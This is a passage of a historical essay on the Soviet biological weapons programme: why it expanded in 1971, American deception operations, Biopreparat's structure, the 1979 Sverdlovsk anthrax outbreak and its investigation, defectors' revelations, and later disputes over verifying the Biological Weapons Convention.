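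The two leading historians differ over how willing the generals were. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff probably did not oppose the prospect of new weapons, while Leitenberg's slides describe a Defence Ministry that was "not enthused" and partly carried on with its older methods. They also differ over the Military-Industrial Commission. Leitenberg thinks it must have had a part in the decision, while Zilinskas thinks it came in only afterwards, when it became essential to the programme's survival. The disagreement about the generals is smaller than it looks. The armed forces had ample money in the Brezhnev years, so an officer who doubted the new weapon could leave it unopposed without losing anything he cared about.

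### The United States and China as rivals

Soviet planners regularly assessed the "correlation of forces", their term for the balance of military, economic and political strength between their country and its opponents. In the early 1970s the General Staff thought that this balance strongly favoured the United States, which led in missile quality and in the command of nuclear forces. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* suggests that Moscow felt insecure even when it had more intercontinental missiles than Washington, because it believed that American intentions were aggressive. Officers also told Hines that they followed American technology closely and usually developed new systems in reaction to it.

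This attitude made Ovchinnikov's proposal easy to accept, because a claim that the Americans were about to exploit a new science needed little proof. Brezhnev also had a political reason to support it. He was improving relations with Washington against some opposition at home. In 1971 he reportedly told the Politburo that the Soviet Union needed Western credits and technology for a while, but would continue massive military programmes and could return to a more aggressive policy by the mid-1980s. A secret programme that would take years to mature fitted that plan.

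The Soviet Union also worried about China. Border fighting in 1969 had come so close to war that Soviet officials sounded out foreigners about a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. According to Danilevich, the General Staff carried out three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Soviet forces were far better equipped, but the border was 4,300 kilometres long and China could send vast numbers of people across it. Many of the Soviet weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought China would have been the target of the new weapons, because its population was so large. This was an informed guess, since none of them had seen a war plan.

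The possible American targets are harder to reconcile with the weapons the Soviet Union built. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a plan to follow a nuclear attack on American cities with epidemics among the survivors, and Zilinskas also treats this as a plausible use. But Leitenberg found that the delivery systems the Soviet military produced could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, which left Europe and China as possible targets. Both accounts can be right if the planners of 1971 hoped for long-range weapons that their engineers never completed. The leaders may also have approved the programme without a settled idea of whom it was for. Leitenberg raises this possibility in his slides, describing a weapons programme that may have "run amok" because so few people outside it had any power to question it.

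### Disbelief in the American renunciation

All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings, where officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. According to Leitenberg's slides, the officers never gave the Biopreparat scientists any evidence. Some scientists thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism, while others may well have believed them. Military scientists knew about the 1972 convention but were told that the Americans were breaking it. Biopreparat scientists claim that nobody told them about the treaty. When it took effect, *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported the news without printing the two articles that ban the weapons and require states to destroy them.

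The briefings show how officials justified the programme to its staff. They are weaker evidence of why the leaders expanded it, because scientists in a new secret institute attended them only after the decision. Zilinskas assumes that the highest intelligence officers saw the raw reports and knew that the Americans had really stopped, but these officers did not have to pass this on. The military intelligence service, the GRU, often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which used the figures to obtain money from the Politburo.

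The United States tried to convince the Soviet government that it had ended its offensive programme by inviting Soviet officials to visit. In August 1972 Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet Minister of Health, led a team of four officials to former biological warfare laboratories that the US government was turning over to cancer research. The conversion had hardly begun, so they saw the building much as the Army had left it. Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that Petrovsky complained at a press conference afterwards of the visit's "superficiality". Wade wondered whether the visitors suspected that offensive research was continuing.

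The visit could not have changed the decision, because the leaders had already made it. Even if they had been undecided, an empty laboratory in one place could not have proved that there was no working one elsewhere. Nixon's policy added to the difficulty because it left room for some secret research. Petrovsky's government was itself hiding a weapons programme in civilian institutes, though he may not have known this. His scepticism could have been sincere, an official pose, or simply the manner of a minister on a foreign tour.

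Zilinskas attributes part of the distrust to mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent behaves as one's own government would. In 1970 an American military journal published an article speculating about "ethnic weapons", agents that would affect some populations more than others. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant that the authorities approved of the idea, and Soviet readers could easily conclude the same about Washington. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals made similar charges in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, citing American budget documents from as early as 1963. Zilinskas has no doubt that both articles reached Smirnov, but the second appeared six years after the decree, so at most it is evidence of what Soviet officers were prepared to say later.

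When the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, it was arranging to hide its own weapons work behind civilian science. This may help explain the suspicion that the Americans had moved their programme to universities and companies, since Soviet officials would naturally have found it plausible that the Americans had done something similar.

### Two American deceptions

Soviet suspicion was wrong, but American agencies had helped to feed it. They ran two operations that later accounts tend to run together.

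The first concerned nerve gas. The journalist David Wise described it in his book *Cassidy's Run* and in a 2000 interview with C-SPAN. In 1959 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) recruited an Army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, and asked him to play volleyball every Thursday at a club near the White House with a Soviet naval officer who worked for the GRU. After six months the officer invited him to dinner. Cassidy pretended to be a traitor for the next 21 years, handing over secret documents that the Joint Chiefs had approved for release. The Soviets trusted him partly because they thought they had found him themselves.

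From 1962 to 1969 Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where the Army developed its nerve gases. His controllers used him to pass the Soviets the formula of a real nerve gas that American chemists had found too unstable to put into weapons. As Wise understood it, the aim was to make Soviet scientists waste years trying to make the gas usable. Wise pieced the story together from about 450 interviews. The Army first told him it had no record of the case, then admitted that a file existed and refused to release it.

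The second operation concerned biological weapons and relied on Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer. Volodarsky and Gordievsky write that he came to the United States on an assignment in 1959 and approached the FBI, which then handled him jointly with the CIA. His superiors in Moscow still thought he was loyal, so they took the false information he sent them for the results of real spying. According to Leitenberg's slides, the Americans at first used him and others to mislead the Soviet Union about which biological agents the United States had chosen for its weapons. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they added the message that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive biological programme. Garthoff brought the case to public notice in *Polyakov's Run* (2000), where he asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

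The message contradicted the President's policy, and the officials who sent it seem to have told hardly anyone. Leitenberg told Congress that the wider effort to mislead Soviet scientists about chemical and biological research began in 1965 under the FBI and the Army, and that other government agencies did not know of the claim about a covert programme. His slides date the discovery to the middle of 1971, when the FBI briefed a group at the State Department and one of those present alerted the NSC. In his testimony, a year after the slides, he said the NSC and the CIA learned of it early in 1971. In both accounts the operation ended by the middle of 1971, before anyone signed the treaty. The CIA's ignorance is surprising if it was handling Polyakov jointly with the FBI, unless the FBI did not tell the CIA what it was giving him to send.

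Nobody outside the government knows how the operation ended. Leitenberg asks in his slides whether the Americans sent a message to correct the earlier ones or just stopped sending them. If they stopped, the GRU had reports of a secret American programme on file and no particular reason to withdraw them.

The nerve-gas operation has a weaker connection with the Soviet decision. Garthoff told a conference at Princeton in 2001 that the Cassidy operation may have spurred the Soviet Union to produce more lethal chemical and biological agents, according to a newsletter report reprinted in Ramsay's *Cold War Stories*. The newsletter also claimed that the operation may have led Moscow to believe that Washington was violating the biological treaty, but this looks like a confusion with the Polyakov case. The United States openly kept its chemical arsenal after 1969, so a false lead about nerve gas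 would not have suggested that it was cheating on biological weapons. There was some overlap, however, because the chemical deception included documents on a toxin, according to Leitenberg's slides.

Experts have not agreed on the effect of the Polyakov message. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the deception "may have led to" a massive expansion of one part of the Soviet programme, as quoted in the Bangor Daily News. FAS quotes them calling it "a horrendous mistake" but reports a milder conclusion, that it may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held. By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded that it did not affect the decision. He had found no mention of it in the Politburo papers he had seen, in any account of the 1971 memorandum, or in interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists. Zilinskas (2016) lists six factors behind the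 decision and does not include the deception.

The witnesses' silence is evidence, but weaker evidence than Leitenberg suggests. The party documents he could read date from 1986 to 1992, fifteen years or more after the decision. An intelligence service protects its sources, so few of the people he interviewed would have known where a report of American cheating came from. The timing also suggests that the false message may have influenced the decision. It went out between the end of 1969 and the middle of 1971, exactly when Smirnov needed evidence against the doubters, and it went to the GRU, the service that Zilinskas believes helped to persuade the generals.

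The message plausibly made the advocates' case easier to win, but there is no good reason to think it created that case. Ovchinnikov had his own motives, and Soviet officials were ready to believe in a hidden American programme without prompting.

### Weighing the explanations

Fear explains the expansion only if Soviet leaders thought the Americans had continued their programme, while the pursuit of a one-sided advantage, which Leitenberg's slides also propose, explains it only if they thought the Americans had stopped. A few intelligence chiefs may have known that the Americans had stopped, while a larger number of generals and officials accepted reports that the work was continuing. Either belief was a reason to expand the Soviet programme, so the leaders did not need to settle which was true.

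Soviet conduct in Geneva does not show whether Moscow sincerely feared secret American laboratories. Such a fear would have been a strong reason to ask for inspections, and Moscow resisted even modest checks. But it already had its own secret programme to protect, so it would have resisted either way. Soviet leaders were also not inclined to accept germ warfare charges uncritically. Their predecessors had accused the United States of using biological weapons in Korea, and Central Committee documents from 1953, published decades later, show that they knew the charges were fraudulent.

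Deterrence in kind explains very little. The American military had defended its biological arsenal as a deterrent, but a weapon deters only if the enemy knows about it, and after April 1972 the Soviet Union could not admit to having one. Zilinskas suggests that the attraction was surprise. An enemy that did not know of a new weapon would have no defence against it, which might help the Soviet Union recover faster than the United States after a nuclear war. This would explain why the leaders wanted new kinds of agent and not just more of the old ones, but the evidence is Zilinskas's own reasoning about Soviet doctrine and the guesses of scientists who had not seen the plans.

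The scientists' ambition is the best-supported part of the account. Several people who knew Ovchinnikov or worked in the system he created describe it independently, and it explains the timing of the expansion and the choice to build new institutes for molecular biology. It cannot explain the whole decision, because ambitious scientists elsewhere also wanted money and their governments did not build secret weapons programmes for them. Ovchinnikov succeeded because the Soviet state paid most readily for arms, because the General Staff already had a directorate with a stake in the weapon, and because rivalry with the United States made it hard for the state to turn down any new technology. The convention was probably more a reason for secrecy than an obstacle. It provided for no inspection, so the leaders could expect to break it undetected, which is one of Zilinskas's six factors.

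No Soviet official in these accounts argues about whether biological weapons could be controlled. The doubters in the Defence Ministry called them unproductive and unnecessary beside nuclear arms. The closest any account comes is Zilinskas's own remark that planners of a war with China would have avoided contagious diseases because they might have spread to neighbouring countries. That is a reason to choose one disease over another, and an advocate like Ovchinnikov would have seen it as a problem for the new science to solve. If officials did discuss control, the records are in the Defence Ministry's closed archives.

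## Biopreparat at work and how it was discovered

After the 1971 decree, the Soviet government hid much of its enlarged programme in institutions with ordinary civilian duties. The best known, Biopreparat, was formed in the mid-1970s under the state directorate for the microbiological industry. A small group set policy for the whole programme: the Defence Ministry's 15th Directorate, the Military-Industrial Commission, and two or three Central Committee staff members. Leitenberg describes the arrangement in his slides for CISSM, the University of Maryland's centre for security studies.

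### Structure, scale and secrecy

Several ministries shared the work.

| Organisation | Part in the programme | Main sites |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Ministry | Military research, production and testing | Institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea |
| Biopreparat | Research using the new biology, and reserve production | Four research institutes, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, and about 40 other sites |
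| Ministry of Agriculture | Weapons against livestock and crops | Five institutes and several reserve plants |
| Ministry of Health | Supporting research | Its network of plague-control institutes |
| Academy of Sciences | Supporting research | Four institutes |

Leitenberg's totals are hard to reconcile. The slides give Biopreparat some 45 sites, but in his 2014 testimony to Congress he put the whole programme, across all the ministries, at 40 to 50 facilities plus the Aral Sea island. The difference probably depends on whether small supporting units are counted. A staff total would depend just as much on who was counted. The Biopreparat institute at Koltsovo in Siberia employed 4,200 people, but only 30 were cleared to know officially that it was working on weapons.

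Biopreparat gave its employees different accounts of their work according to their clearance. The outermost cover story, or "legend", was that an institute did civilian research, which made up about 15 per cent of its work. Some employees were told that it also did secret research on defence against biological attack. Only people with special "F" clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. Two KGB departments in each institute kept the records and controlled all communications. The institutes used post office box numbers as addresses, and even Politburo papers referred only to "Special Problems".

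Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought that hardly anyone inside could have believed the legends. He said that only someone very naive could have failed to understand the purpose of the work. He may have been right about the scientists, but they could guess what their laboratories were for without knowing when, or against whom, the state meant to use the products. Biopreparat's managers did not know that either, because the General Staff made those decisions.

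### What the programme produced

Biopreparat's general aim was to alter microbes so that an enemy's medicines, vaccines and detectors would work less well against them. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of this research followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969. He also reports that the Defense Department had carelessly published details of its biological munitions, which Soviet engineers apparently copied. Both findings support Meselson's warning about pioneering the weapon for others.

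The programme's production capacity was much more impressive than its arsenal. At least seven or eight reserve plants could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to prepare for a major war. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and their means of delivery. (Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, told Gorbachev the figure was 12 in 1985.) Yet the stocks still contained only older, unmodified microbes. The modified ones were ready by about 1990, when the Soviet state was close to collapse.

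Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States and took the name Ken Alibek, claimed that the Soviet Union had fitted intercontinental missiles to carry biological weapons. Leitenberg rejects this, saying that the claim did not appear in Alibek's debriefings, that American intelligence does not believe the weapon existed, and that engineers began such a project in the 1970s but never completed it. Alibek's senior post gives weight to his evidence on Biopreparat, but missiles were outside its work.

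### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

Outsiders got their first strong hint of the programme from an accident at one of the Defence Ministry's own institutes. In April 1979 people began to die of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals, but people can catch it by handling or eating infected animals, or by breathing in the bacterium's spores. Local officials burned uninspected meat at highway checkpoints, had fire brigades wash down buildings, and vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Posters warned the public about contaminated meat, which remained the official explanation for the outbreak.

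Rumours reached the West in October 1979, when a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident with thousands of deaths. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, published the American documents on the case. In its first report, also in October 1979, the CIA estimated 40 to 60 deaths and found too little evidence to blame an illegal store of weapons. Analysts then rechecked satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and learned that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited. By 1980 the CIA was calling the evidence for a biological warfare agent circumstantial but "compelling".

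Washington raised the matter with Moscow in March 1980. The Soviet news agency Tass answered with an article titled "A Germ of Lying", which accused the Americans of spurring the arms race and casting doubt on the treaty.

*Intelligence Assessment*, a 1980 interagency document that the State Department has since published, records a disagreement among American officials. The intelligence committee on weapons found a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active programme at Sverdlovsk. The State Department agreed that the accident there had involved biological warfare stocks, but saw inadequate evidence that the site was still producing them. The treaty had required the Soviet Union to destroy its stocks by the end of 1975, so keeping them was a violation even if production had stopped.

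The most prominent doubter was Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence. The analysts believed that some victims had fallen ill from eating contaminated meat, so he expected cases of intestinal anthrax, but the intelligence reports contained none. This made him distrust the sources, who were mostly repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time also told him he had seen nothing unusual.

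In 1986 Meselson discussed the outbreak in Moscow with four of the doctors who had dealt with it, and told American officials that the Soviet story "seemed to hang together" but needed checking. The State Department complained that he had not asked tough questions. In April 1988 he arranged for Soviet physicians to present their case in the United States. They reported 96 patients, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with the skin form, and said that all 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. Meselson called this account "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. The CIA called the account a fabrication. Its analysts were not persuaded by the explanation that so many of the dead were men because the head of a household got the largest portion of meat.

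### The field study of 1992 and 1993

Russia let Meselson bring a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992, and he returned in August 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, tried to find where each victim had been just before falling ill. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the cases from other sources. The best was a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. The team compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, as well as nine survivors or their families.

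The investigators identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. They knew both the home and workplace of 66 of the 77, and mapped where these people had probably spent the day in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

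Five of the victims were army reservists who neither lived nor worked in the strip, but had attended classes at a neighbouring base that began on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the line of the strip for most of that day and seldom came from that direction for the rest of April. The first patients fell ill on 4 April. Meselson and colleagues concluded from this evidence that a cloud of anthrax had escaped from the military facility during the day on 2 April.

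The study refuted the tainted meat story, which Meselson had considered plausible five years earlier. "This is definitive proof," he told reporters, as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The study also corrected the intelligence agencies, which had been right about the source of the outbreak but wrong about the later deaths. Their analysts could not see how a single release could go on killing people for nearly two months, so they supposed that later victims had eaten infected meat. The spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before a person falls ill, and Meselson had been right to find the agencies' account of the later deaths unconvincing.

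It was still unclear what the compound was doing and how much had escaped. Meselson and colleagues estimated the release at less than a gram, which was small enough for a laboratory doing defensive research. The Defense Intelligence Agency had put it at up to ten kilograms, which would imply a weapons plant. William Patrick, a veteran of the American programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure. The study's low and high estimates differ by a factor of 150, depending on assumptions about how susceptible people are, so they cannot establish the site's purpose on their own.

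Other evidence is more conclusive. Alibek said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and Zilinskas says the institute's main function was mass production for weapons. Alibek also told Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, and that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the rest of the city. His account of the accident is second-hand, and that figure is a guess.

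The Russian military has never accepted any of this. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior official in the Defence Ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, said in an interview that nobody on the base had fallen ill. But the Russian government's compensation list included five people who lived in Compound 19. Yevstigneyev also said he had compared three explanations by computer and that sabotage meant to compromise the institute had scored highest.

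The Sverdlovsk accident bears on Nixon's claim ten years earlier that biological weapons could be uncontrollable. Anthrax escaped its makers and killed dozens of their fellow citizens, most of whom had nothing to do with the weapon. But it did not spread from person to person, and a standard model of cloud dispersal reproduced the shape of the strip. The accident showed that the makers could not be relied on to contain the agent, though its behaviour once released was fairly predictable.

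The Soviet leaders continued the program after the accident. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the region in 1979, recalled complaining to the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, who telephoned Ustinov and ordered the production facilities scrapped. Yeltsin believed this had been done but later learned that the laboratories had moved to another region. The government transferred large-scale production to Stepnogorsk, in a more isolated part of the country.

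### Suspicion without proof

American officials suspected the Soviet Union of cheating for ten years before they had a witness from inside the programme. Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and Moscow could veto any investigation under the treaty. Leitenberg counts six or seven formal American protests under Presidents Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. The Soviet foreign ministry replied that the Americans were harming the treaty or destroying détente.

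Better access might not have been enough, because officials at Compound 19 could say, as they later did, that they were working on a vaccine, which the treaty allowed. In a paper declassified in 2015, the CIA acknowledged that the Soviet programme was organised so that Moscow could limit it to research and testing that might pass as defensive, and still produce enough agent for weapons within months of starting production. The reserve plants later turned out to fit this description. A state could keep such plants without holding a large illegal stockpile for an intelligence agency to find.

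The poor quality of the reports was another difficulty. By the autumn of 1980, American files contained estimates of the Sverdlovsk death toll ranging from 40 to 2,000. Some sources mistakenly described an explosion.

The Reagan administration also weakened its case against the Soviet programme by linking it to a weaker accusation. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a 1986 public booklet, accused Moscow in the same sentence of keeping an offensive programme and of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, eventually found the second charge, known as "yellow rain", unsubstantiated. Scientists who had followed that dispute had some reason to doubt the first charge, which was true and, as Wampler and Blanton observe, understated.

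Despite its suspicions, Washington did not reconsider its own renunciation. None of the documents that Wampler and Blanton describe proposes a return to biological weapons, although many are heavily censored. A legal memorandum from about 1982 is about how to charge Moscow with breaking the treaty. No official seems to have written down why rearmament was not an option, but Soviet cheating did not affect the main judgements of 1969, that retaliation with disease would come too late and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. By then the United States was also bound by the treaty. If it had withdrawn to rearm, it would have lost its standing to accuse the Soviet Union and given other governments a reason to leave too.

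The other half of Nixon's policy, his promise that intelligence would protect the country from surprise, did less well. The agencies detected that something was wrong, but they learned the extent of the Soviet programme only when one of its directors told them.

### Pasechnik and the protest of 1990

Pasechnik ran one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in late October 1989. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but Hoffman and Leitenberg both give October.) Over several months he described the system to British officials, who shared his account with the Americans.

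The Soviet leadership understood what he could reveal. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) traces its reaction using papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official. In December 1989 senior officials decided to maintain the meat story. On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry sent 15 people a draft that proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict all the government's statements that it had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the wording, calling it unfortunate and ambiguous. Katayev and a colleague commented that Karpov had "no right to disclose" such information.

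On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest. They said they knew of a large secret programme and that their governments wanted to settle the matter without publicity. Alibek, who was still working for Biopreparat, took Karpov the written reply that his organisation and the Military-Industrial Commission had drafted. According to Alibek, Karpov said he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and that "none of what is written here is true". Alibek later called the reply a lie from beginning to end.

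Accounts still differ on how much Mikhail Gorbachev knew. The Politburo had discussed the programme since November 1986, when Soviet leaders began to expect that a treaty on chemical weapons would bring foreign inspectors. It planned to destroy the stocks within 18 months and keep the research, but the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat repeatedly obtained extensions, and the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's part unclear until 15 May 1990, the day after the protest, when Zaikov sent him a letter about the programme. The letter was selective and repeated the claim that the Americans were doing the same. Leitenberg has no doubt that Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal when he denied it to Western leaders. These views are compatible if Gorbachev knew that the programme existed but relied for the details on officials who misled him. However,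 Leitenberg also lists Gorbachev among four people who knew everything, which is hard to reconcile with his own finding that the military habitually lied to Gorbachev.

Western leaders kept raising the matter, as many as 15 times by July 1991. Three days after the protest, US Secretary of State James Baker brought it up with Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze as they drove to see a monastery at Zagorsk, where the military also had a biological institute. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be so, but would check. In late July officials met twice in Zaikov's office to write his answer. Using these talking points, titled *Biological weapons* in translation, Shevardnadze told Baker on 1 August, "We have no biological weapons." He also offered to let Americans visit any facility they had named, and even work there. He later alluded to the episode in his memoirs, adding that lying is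 always unproductive.

The offer led to the first British and American visits in January 1991, and the visitors came away more suspicious than before. The British and American governments did not press their case in public. Gorbachev was accepting German reunification and deep cuts in Soviet forces in Europe while the Baltic republics tried to leave the Soviet Union, and Leitenberg concludes that they did not want to weaken him further.

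### Yeltsin's admission and Alibek's defection

Yeltsin had less reason to protect the secret, because he believed the KGB and the military had lied to him about the deaths in Sverdlovsk, his own city. He took power in Moscow when the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, and the Americans soon pressed him for a public admission. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union had violated the convention and that an accident at a military facility had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. On 11 April he issued a decree that committed Russia to the convention.

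"We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush," Yeltsin said in an interview published on 30 April, adding that some of his own experts had done everything they could to keep the truth from him. In another interview, on 27 May, he said that the KGB had admitted the military's responsibility for Sverdlovsk. Western governments now had an acknowledgement from the Russian head of state, which they had lacked since 1979.

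Yeltsin admitted to the programme but did not have firm control of it. Two of the generals in charge had advised him to continue it. He promised Western leaders that he would dismiss them and two of their colleagues, but he never did. Another of the four, Anatoly Kuntsevich, headed the commission Yeltsin set up to oversee disarmament, and soon expressed doubt that the Sverdlovsk infection had come from the military site.

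Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992, after Yeltsin's admission, so he did not first expose the program, but he added detail. He had run the Stepnogorsk plant before becoming Biopreparat's deputy director, and could describe production more directly than Pasechnik, who had come from a research institute. American specialists visited Stepnogorsk in 1995, after Kazakhstan had become independent.

### Did cheating give Moscow a usable advantage?

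The Soviet Union had a weapon that its main rival had given up, and it hid the scale of the work for well over a decade. This might have helped it in a war in Europe, and China was also within range. Zilinskas suggests Soviet forces could have made the defenders of ports and airfields ill and then taken the facilities intact, and he thinks the NATO countries were poorly prepared for such an attack.

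But the advantage applied only to a war of that kind, because Moscow could not threaten anyone with a secret weapon or deliver it to the American mainland. An attack on NATO's forces would also have risked a nuclear reply. No such war occurred, so nobody can say whether that risk would have deterred Soviet commanders.

There is little sign that the Soviets had worked out how to use their biological weapons. The CIA did not know what effect the new agents might have on Soviet doctrine, and Leitenberg still lists it as unresolved whether the Central Committee ever discussed plans for their use. The Defence Ministry's closed archives may contain such plans. But secrecy would have made them hard to carry out, because few officers on the General Staff knew of the programme, and an army cannot easily train for a weapon that most of its commanders don't know about.

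An American biological arsenal would have done little to reduce whatever advantage Moscow had, because a slow means of retaliation would not have protected a port or an airfield from disease. The more serious American weaknesses were poor defences and poor knowledge of the Soviet programme, and the United States already had both in 1969, when it still possessed biological weapons.

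## The ban since 1992

After Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, Russia, Britain and the United States tried to arrange their own inspections, which the treaty lacked. In a joint statement that September, Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit any non-military biological site at any time. The visitors could go where they liked, take samples, interview staff and make recordings. Russian experts would then make comparable visits in Britain and the United States, and working groups would settle the rules for visiting military sites.

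British and American teams visited several Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited Western sites, including Pfizer plants. But the three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites. No Western team entered the Defence Ministry's institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk or Sverdlovsk, and the visits lapsed later in the 1990s.

Russia reasonably wanted equal treatment, but the visits had different purposes. The British and Americans wanted to know whether a programme that Russia had just admitted to was over, while the Russians were looking for an American one that had ended twenty years earlier. The agreement also gave access in the wrong order, starting with Biopreparat, which Pasechnik and Alibek had already described, when the West knew least about the Defence Ministry's own institutes. In later years Western governments learned more about some former Biopreparat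 institutes by paying their scientists to do civilian research. That access depended on Russian goodwill and shrank as relations worsened.

### Iraq

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War, when the Security Council's ceasefire terms called on it to do so. Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists Iraq beside the Soviet Union as a notable violator. That description fits Iraq's conduct after 1991 better than its 1980s programme, because before ratifying, Iraq had promised only not to undermine the treaty.

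The United Nations inspectors who went to Iraq in 1991 had far greater powers than any treaty gives. They could go almost anywhere in a defeated country under economic sanctions. Even so, Iraq denied until July 1995 that it had had an offensive biological programme. By then the inspectors had found that it had imported much more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. In August a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected, and Iraq then admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

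Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, but it could not produce records that satisfied the inspectors. American and British leaders treated the gap in the records as a sign of a hidden arsenal and made it part of their case for invading in 2003. The American-led search that followed found no stocks. Inspection had therefore worked fairly well at exposing a programme but badly at proving that one had ended. Anyone who wants a verified biological ban has to decide which of these tasks to give inspectors, since no likely system could prove to everyone's satisfaction that a programme had ended.

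South Africa, a party to the convention since 1975, also ran a small secret programme in the 1980s, which became public after the end of apartheid. Defectors, a lost war and changes of government, rather than the convention's own procedures, exposed the Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes.

### The protocol that Washington rejected

In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a legally binding protocol to add the missing checks. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had drafted a compromise text. Under it, governments would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, a new international organisation would visit some of them, and a party could ask it to investigate a suspected violation.

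In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that further amendment could not save it. He argued that it would not catch a government determined to cheat, and that visits would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. At the review conference that December, Under Secretary of State John Bolton asked the parties to end the negotiating group's mandate. The conference then adjourned for a year.

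Thirty years earlier, American delegates had told the Geneva conference that inspections for biological weapons were unnecessary because the weapons had so little military value. By 2001 Washington considered them a grave threat, and Bolton publicly named governments he suspected of pursuing them. The United States still did not want inspections, now arguing that they would not work.

That objection was partly sound, since inspectors would still have struggled to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant. But the protocol's supporters could defend it without claiming that visits would catch every violator, because even a false declaration would have given other governments something specific to question.

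The United States also had its own activities to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American projects that reproduced parts of foreign weapons programmes to study them, including a test of a replica Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the work defensive, and Nixon's secret order of 1969 had left room for studying "offensive aspects". A foreign inspector would have had difficulty telling such a project from a violation, which gave Washington good reason to dislike the protocol and other governments good reason to want it.

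The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes discussions of verification as largely stagnant since the American refusal, and calls the convention "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". Leonard, who negotiated it for the United States, had earlier called it a "gentleman's agreement" too.

### Findings and counter-accusations

In a 1992 declaration to the United Nations, Russia acknowledged an offensive programme that had lasted until March of that year. Its officials have since returned to denying or avoiding the subject, and the United States has resumed its accusations. The US State Department (2020) quotes its 1984 compliance report, which found that the Soviet Union maintained an offensive biological programme and had repeatedly violated the convention. In the April 2025 edition, the US State Department (2025) again judged that Russia has an offensive programme and is violating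 the convention. Between the two reports, Moscow had also promised to end the programme and let in foreign visitors.

The 2025 report also accuses North Korea of running an offensive programme. It is more guarded about Iran and China, saying that Iran has not given up its intention to research agents for offensive use and that some Chinese activities raise concern. The department believes that China had an offensive programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and The Washington Times (2025) reports its complaint that nobody ever verified that the programme was dismantled. China denies ever having had one. A similar, long-standing complaint against Russia is that its annual declarations do not show what became of the Soviet programme.

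These are one government's judgements, based largely on evidence it does not publish, and they change with little explanation. The 2005 edition named six states, according to Arms Control Today. Two of them, Cuba and Syria, have no section on biological weapons in the 2025 edition. An outsider can't tell whether those countries stopped the suspected work or the analysts decided it had never begun. Around the time of the 2005 edition, a senior American official called checking compliance with the convention a "real challenge".

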